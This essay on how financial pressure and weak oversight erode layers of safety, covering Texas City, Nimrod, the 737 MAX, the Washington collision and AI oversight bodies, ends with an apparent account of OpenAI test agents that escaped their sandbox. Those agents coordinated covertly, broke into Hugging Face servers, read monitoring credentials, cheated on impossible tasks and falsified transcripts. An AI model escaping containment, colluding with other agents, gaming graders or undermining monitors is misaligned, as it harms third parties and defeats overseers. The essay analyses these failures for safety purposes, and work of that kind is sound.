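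Caskey and Ozel describe two likely reasons in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among companies that only just met their earnings forecasts, injuries were higher where spending that managers can easily cut, such as training and oversight, had fallen, and where each employee produced more. The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody can observe the pressure to meet forecasts directly. Some companies meet their forecasts by luck, and a rush of orders could raise both profits and injuries without any decision to neglect safety.

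They also found that the link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. A rush of orders does not easily explain these differences. Managers seem to protect safety better when someone makes them notice the consequences of neglecting it. This is also consistent with Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their goals.

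Studies have linked investor pressure to both safer and more dangerous workplaces. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, perhaps because analysts ask about safety and act as outside monitors. But Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, find that US coal mines become less safe when publicly traded companies own them, mainly where productivity rises most. Both results could be true, since analysts might discourage neglect in general while managers still take shortcuts to meet a forecast that is within easy reach.

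### When private equity buys a hospital or a factory

A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money and loans, and often sells them within three to seven years. The purchased company usually has to repay the loans. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 US hospitals before and after such a purchase with 259 similar hospitals, using 4.8 million Medicare stays from 2009 to 2019. It counted harms that patients suffered in the hospital and that good care can often prevent, such as falls and certain infections.

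After the purchase, this harm rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or by 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27% and bloodstream infections from central lines by 38%, although the hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Infections per line therefore rose by roughly 64% (1.377 / 0.838). Part of that increase could have come from the hospitals reserving lines for sicker patients. Surgical infections doubled, but there were too few operations to be sure that the purchase contributed.

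The main weakness of this evidence is that private equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, though they do not seem to choose failing ones. According to Miller, in *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital*, most buyouts are of successful operations that can take on debt. The mix of patients also changes after a purchase. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that purchased hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 12%. Kannan and colleagues found that purchased hospitals treated slightly younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. This may explain why deaths in the hospital fell slightly, a difference that had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

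A 2025 study by the same group found seven additional deaths per 10,000 emergency department visits after private equity firms acquired hospitals, a 13% increase (Miller, *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*). Salary spending fell by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, relative to other hospitals. But deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Either the cuts there did less harm, or the hospitals sent their sickest patients elsewhere.

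Other health care studies found no harm, or a benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* found lower mortality among heart attack patients and no significant difference for four other conditions. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices. In Germany, *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that heart attack deaths fell by about a tenth after hospitals were acquired. Those hospitals became more likely to run a unit for opening blocked heart arteries and briefly had more nurses.

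The strongest contrary result comes from outside health care. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of 244 listed US companies and found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15%. They fell less after buyouts with more debt, which agrees with the earlier finding that debt raises injuries. Other changes evidently outweighed the effect of the debt. Executives described closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business, and injury rates fell more where short-term investors had held many of the shares.

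Much of the difference may come from what the new owners cut. The listed companies lost jobs mostly at workplaces with few injuries, probably back offices. The hospitals cut spending on bedside staff, who are a layer of defense. Such cuts are not always permanent. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* finds that spending tended to rise again when a second private equity firm bought a hospital.

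### Injuries that nobody reports

Most of the workplace studies use injury logs that employers keep themselves. A worker who fears a layoff may hide a sprained back, and a supervisor with a safety bonus may prefer not to hear about it. Financial pressure could therefore lower the number of recorded injuries while raising the number of real ones. In the studies of debt and profit forecasts, this would hide part of the effect. In the study of buyouts, it could make safety appear to improve when it had not.

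Cohn and colleagues checked for this. Surprise government inspections found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests a real improvement. But Cohn and Wardlaw had argued in 2016 that injuries can rise without any increase in violations, which weakens the check. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), an earlier draft of the paper, includes a second check. If fear of layoffs were keeping workers from reporting injuries, reported injury rates would have fallen further where companies had cut more jobs, but they did not.

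### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through a stack open to the air, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 people.

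In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, traced the causes of the explosion to spending decisions. BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco and in 1999 told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The cuts left one operator running three units from a control room desk that two people had once shared, and the training department shrank from 28 people to eight. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days or more in a row. Managers had also passed up a chance to connect the open stack to a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapor.

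BP pointed out that maintenance spending had risen in the years before the explosion, but the CSB found that much of the increase went to environmental requirements and repairs after breakdowns. Preventive work can therefore decline even when the total maintenance budget rises.

Meanwhile the refinery's injury rate was improving, even in 2004, when three workers died there. That rate gives almost no information about whether a tower will overflow, because such events are rare and have different causes from falls and cuts. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. But in a survey a few months before the explosion, many workers at Texas City had described a real fear of dying at work.

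The Baker panel did not find enough evidence that BP had intentionally withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. This does not contradict the CSB's findings. Executives set a general target, and managers further down had to decide what to give up, so the refinery could become less safe without anyone choosing that outcome.

### Nimrod, 2006

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe. Parts of the layout that made this possible dated from 1969, and later modifications had made it more dangerous. This latent condition was therefore much older than any recent budget cut.

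The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to find it between 2001 and 2005, when the plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case. A safety case lists a system's hazards and argues that each is under control. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave the Ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not challenge this properly. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

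Haddon-Cave connected this failure to a 1998 defense review. The ministry merged its support organizations, reorganized them repeatedly, and ordered a 20% cut in costs by 2005. A former senior officer told him that engineers in the 1990s had needed to master airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets. Staff who should have questioned the safety case had less time and authority to do so.

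However, the ministry did pay for the safety case, and Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. More money would not have helped if nobody expected to find anything. The cuts and reorganizations distracted people from a check that was already weak, so they contributed less directly than the cuts at Texas City did.

### What managers cut first

In both cases, the work that suffered could be skipped with no immediate effect. Passengers complain the same morning if the bus company cancels a route, but nobody complains if it cancels brake training, and the mechanics have more time for repairs. Cohn and Wardlaw also note that companies generally do not track safety spending, and that its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors.

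Cutting maintenance can appear to save money even when it raises expected losses by more than it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping some maintenance saves $200,000 a year but doubles the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The expected loss rises by $500,000 a year, more than twice the saving. But a manager who stays for three years has a 99.4% chance of seeing no accident, compared with 99.7% if the maintenance continues, so almost every manager who makes this cut will leave with lower costs and no accident on their record.

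Smaller harms do cost companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. If it is even roughly right, some companies cut safety spending because they need cash now rather than because the cuts are profitable.

### From injuries to disasters

The evidence for causation is strongest for everyday injuries in listed US companies outside banking and utilities, where studies of three separate financial shocks found similar results. For airlines, Rose's evidence supports a causal effect among small carriers, but Madsen's results leave it unclear how accident risk changes as finances worsen. Hospital acquisitions followed by staff cuts probably harm some patients, while those that bring new equipment or nurses may help them. None of this research shows that financial distress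 generally causes explosions at refineries or chemical plants, and the Texas City explosion suggests that injury rates are a poor guide to that risk.

The effect could be larger for disasters than for injuries. If a budget cut made each of five independent layers of defense miss 10% more hazards, 61% more would get through all five (1.1⁵ = 1.61), though nobody has measured such an effect.

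## What is lost when the regulator itself is weakened?

Outside inspection is one of the few layers of defense that a company's managers cannot cut when money is short. If the regulator weakens, the company loses a check that prevents injuries, and perhaps the only one independent of its budget, managers and assumptions. Few people notice the loss because the rules and certificates stay in place.

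### What an inspection adds

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. The workplaces they see are therefore more dangerous than average, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. California's regulator also chooses some workplaces at random, which offers a way around this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

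Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival. The drops in injuries and costs imply that the average injury cost about 19% less (0.74 / 0.91 ≈ 0.81). Inspections therefore seem to prevent serious injuries at least as well as minor ones, although a few expensive claims can change this figure considerably.

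The same researchers also ran a large trial of federal inspections. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the inspection program targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction.

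These results may understate what a regulator contributes. Employers at the uninspected workplaces in California knew that an inspector might come, and some were probably more careful for that reason. The 9% is the effect of one visit, and abolishing the regulator could have a larger effect. However, the studies counted everyday injuries, which were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion at Texas City. Disasters are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether inspections prevent them. A canceled inspection is also easy to overlook because, like a skipped test of a fire pump, it leaves no record of the fault it would have found.

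### The Boeing 737 MAX

An inspector who depends on the company for information adds much less. The bus company's inspector, for example, might read the maintenance forms in the office and never look under a bus.

Something similar happened when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a new program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

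The FAA has to certify every new airliner, but US law lets it authorize the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

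Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds, but many FAA engineers did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change, which helped keep MCAS out of airline pilots' manuals. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

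The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. A House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes cites a company survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Suppose a company's engineers miss 10% of dangerous faults, and a regulator working independently would miss 20%. Together they would miss 2%. If the regulator examined only the faults the company described to it, they would miss the full 10%, however skilled the regulator's staff were. If the company also concealed faults, the figure would be higher.

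After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the planes keep flying and relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. By then the FAA had the information it had lacked earlier, but it had underestimated how urgent the problem was.

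### The collision near Washington, 2025

On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that runs close to the approach to one of the runways. The tower and the pilots relied on visual separation, in which the helicopter's crew says it can see the airplane and promises to keep clear of it. The airplane's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never noticed the danger.

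The NTSB's chairwoman told Congress that, according to the investigators' analysis, the FAA had access to several sets of data that pointed to the risk of a collision (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

| Source | Period | What it recorded near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
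| Onboard collision avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 instructions to maneuver per month |
| Automated risk detection | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters per month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar archive | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 encounters per month within 500 feet, involving helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 |

Pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while the radar archive contains about 67 encounters a year at under 500 feet. The two sources use different criteria, but the gap suggests that a regulator relying on voluntary reports would have missed most of the close calls.

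Nobody at the FAA had used the radar archive to track close encounters before the accident. The agency's automated system generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, and a helicopter could pass very close to an airplane without breaking one if its crew had the airplane in sight and the controller had approved.

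The tower controllers had recognized the danger long before. After a near miss in 2013, their working group proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Their superiors did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because hotspots were a category for ground movements. Investigators found no evidence of the yearly chart reviews that the FAA's own rules required.

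The tower had enough controllers on the night of the collision to give the helicopters to a second person, so lack of staff does not explain the accident. The supervisor left one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the impact. Until 2023, a supervisor had to record when and why the tower combined those two jobs. The NTSB thinks dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk of combining them. It also cites Vaughan and Rasmussen, and describes how practice drifted among controllers and helicopter crews who had learned to "make it work".

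The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so the information stayed within one agency. The separate oversight service it had set up in 2004 was also part of the FAA. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and a few talked to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. According to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review its data and to act on recommendations.

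The NTSB is more independent but can only make recommendations. After a 2019 collision between sightseeing planes in Alaska, it asked the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic in areas with many sightseeing flights. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements of this kind. In an NTSB simulation of that collision, such a system gave the airline crew a first warning 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds in the actual accident. The recommendation would not have covered the airliner, so accepting it might not have saved anyone.

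### The bodies that examine frontier AI

Governments began to set up bodies to examine frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2023. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year. The administration renamed the body from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

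The center has also lost two directors. The first was hired and fired within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent institute has been doing the job as well as his own. In May the center published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing its results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

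Members of Congress have proposed to strengthen the center. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give it a basis in law (Roll Call (2026), *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a draft that would raise its funding to $100 million a year but keep its standards voluntary. In September two senators went further and proposed an AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

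The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. It reported having more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The British government founded it without legal power to demand access to models, so it has tested them by agreement with the labs.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills dates them to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients.

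However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person per company, whereas the FAA had about 45 people for Boeing alone and still missed the change to MCAS. The tasks differ, and software can do part of an evaluation, but critics in Europe have complained that enforcement is slow and under-resourced (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

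### How far each body depends on the labs

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known resources | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| How it gets access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or by order |
| Can it fine a lab? | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Little money, no permanent head | A lab can decline | Few evaluators per company |

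A lab that grants access voluntarily can also decide when testers see a model and how long they have. If the testers need the lab's cooperation for the next model too, they have a reason to avoid a public dispute. Legal powers reduce this dependence, but officials cannot request documents about a problem they have never heard of. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI law, that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

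The same report describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report violations to the AI Office. At Washington's airport, the people who knew most about the danger worked in the tower. A confidential channel could help more than another set of forms because what workers know would not have to pass through the lab's managers.

Expertise is harder to obtain by law than access to models. A lab's engineers know how they trained a model and what went wrong along the way, while an outside evaluator must learn much of this by running tests or asking them. Britain's larger budget lets its institute hire people who can design their own tests, although a lab may refuse to take part. The EU can order a lab to hand over a model, but it needs enough specialists to find faults the lab missed. The US center is currently the weakest of the three, with neither a large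 staff budget nor the power to compel labs to cooperate.

### Private auditors as a separate layer

Private auditors could supply some of the missing capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organizations use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. Auditors would examine a company's security, decision-making and internally used models as well as its released models, because a lab can run a dangerous model for its own work before any customer sees it.

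The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they would see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, for technical and organizational reasons.

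Today most outside assessments use only public information. When a lab gives assessors further access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish. An audit can also go out of date within days, because labs keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. A similar rule in Zurich would have required the supervisor to reconsider the one-controller night shift when the technicians arrived.

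A private auditor does not depend on a government's budget or on who wins an election, so the troubles of the US center would not automatically spread to it. But if the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the lab's money becomes the coupling factor. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case did not challenge it properly, and accountants have approved the books of companies that later collapsed. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain business if it were adopted.

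A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the payment problem has a remedy. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because assessing a model is much more difficult than measuring smoke, but a regulator could still choose and pay a lab's auditors in this way. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they propose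 a body to supervise auditors.

The US government has so far left such arrangements to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Three of the four belong to the company, so a financial crisis or a change of leadership could weaken them together. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,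 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may also let the industry set up its own safety standards body.

Even an independent auditor with full access cannot stop a release. Years before the collision, the controllers in Washington identified the dangerous stretch of Route 4, but they had no authority to move it. An auditor who found a comparable weakness at a lab would need a board or regulator willing to act on it. Of the three government bodies, only the EU AI Office can order a company to act.

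## What did the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about an AI lab's defenses?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem about six weeks before the break-in and again two weeks before, but the tests continued. The case resembles the accidents that Turner and Reason studied, in which weaknesses and warnings existed long before the harm. But no published account attributes it to a budget cut or an outside shock, so it shows what can go wrong in a well-funded lab during ordinary work.

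### What staff saw and decided

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent (a copy of a model that works by itself with software tools) had to break into a piece of flawed software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

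The agents began using a shared internal service as a message board. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

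The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report OpenAI published the same day, August 26.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
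| July 4 to 6 | The shared service crashed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
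| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

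### Safeguards left out of the test

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards around the test, much as the test plan at Chernobyl began by switching off a safeguard. OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within the task, and, in its coding tool, an optional second model that reviews risky actions beforehand. All of these could make a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability. Without them, the sandbox had to contain agents that the company had asked to hack.

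However, the need for an accurate measurement does not explain why OpenAI ran this evaluation without another layer of defense, its monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. A monitor that only watches would not have held the agents back, so it need not have distorted the result. The monitors already covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding work. According to OpenAI, the monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research work, which sounds more like a gap in coverage than a decision to accept a risk.

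Several layers were therefore missing because the work counted as research rather than a product. In common-cause failure analysis, the coupling factor was the kind of environment the agents worked in. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

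The agents also threatened OpenAI's monitoring. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by July 19 the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that raised the alerts. An intruder with such credentials might have been able to weaken detection after getting past containment.

The evaluation had a flaw of its own. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

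(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that could not succeed honestly rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. This latent condition nearly meets Reason's 1990 test, which is that it could be identified before an accident. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks at any time, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. It would have been harder to foresee that the agents would look for answers on another company's servers.

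### What one team knew and another did not

At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before July. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or the significance of its messages on July 5. Responders had traced activity to the board only eight days earlier. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach those leaders.

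This may be partly because the problem spanned two specialties. Security staff look for intruders and software flaws, while alignment staff look for misaligned models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Mine safety staff had a similarly narrow focus before the Aberfan disaster.

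On July 5 and 6, responders treated the incident as a security problem. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and removed the credentials the agents had used. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. When the evaluations resumed on July 7, the sandbox was better protected, but the unsolvable tasks were still in the test and the monitors that read reasoning were still off. On July 8, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

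The research model had been in training while the old board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had become more common as training went on. Some agents had also been rewarded for solving tasks by unintended means, which reinforced that behavior. Repairing a shared service could not change what the model had learned. The bus company would make the same mistake if it replaced a cracked brake hose but left hoses off the inspection checklist.

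### How much of this is hindsight?

Because Reason's model fits any accident in hindsight, a fairer check considers only what people knew on the day they made each decision.

The decision of June 27 is hard to condemn on this basis. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking is roughly what staff would expect from it. They may have dismissed many similar alerts correctly, and OpenAI has not published how many there were. But the right decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Stopping is worth it if

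p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alert signals a real escape, L is the loss from an escape, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $50,000 and an escape costs $20 million. Stopping is then worth it whenever p is above 0.25%. Someone who judged the alert 99% likely to be harmless would probably be right about that, and would still be wrong to continue. But if only one alert in 1,000 were real, the company would spend $50 million on pauses to prevent a single $20 million escape. Without a record of past alerts, outsiders cannot tell which situation the on-call staff were in.

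The restart on July 7 is easier to criticize. By then, responders had evidence that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service, and the June investigation had tied suspicious activity there to ExploitGym. They could have seen from this evidence that isolation had failed, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not reported who approved the restart or what evidence they relied on.

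OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without it, readers can't check whether the staff overlooked the danger, recognized and accepted it, or assumed that another team was handling it.

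The outside investigation does not fill this gap. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, which left out the sighting in late May. METR also notes that OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs were out of scope, and that the three researchers did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of who knew what therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Its admissions are believable because they embarrass the company, but nobody can check what the account leaves out.

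OpenAI says in its report that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim also benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, and they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the responders correctly investigated an alert but let the evaluation run.

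The incident was also easier to detect than some future ones might be. Agents often wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders. However, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

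Turner's incubation period is the safety-science theory that best fits the incident. People believed that the sandbox isolated the agents, and events that contradicted this belief accumulated for weeks. Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits less well, because the published record contains only one explicit decision to continue, on June 27, and one restart, and it gives no sign of a formal limit that staff gradually relaxed. Someone with access to the earlier alerts could test for normalization properly by checking whether staff dismissed them more quickly as the spring went on.

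According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The three labs may share a latent condition, the belief that a test environment will contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also make it less likely that OpenAI's management alone was to blame.

### A failure without a shock

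The Texas City refinery had cut its training staff, and Zurich's air traffic control center was short of controllers. Nobody has reported comparable cuts or shortages at OpenAI before the missed warnings. The incident is therefore evidence that a lab can have serious latent conditions without financial trouble, and that money alone does not make layers of defense independent. The incident does not show how much worse those layers would perform under strain.

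Even a well-funded lab can face pressure to launch new models quickly. Rasmussen would expect this to have the same effect as pressure to save money, since both reward people for skipping steps that have no visible benefit. Former staff have said that OpenAI moves too fast, but no document links the June 27 decision or the July 7 restart to a deadline.

### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI also reorganized its safety work that summer. The chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems team for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim lead. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under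 a research leader.

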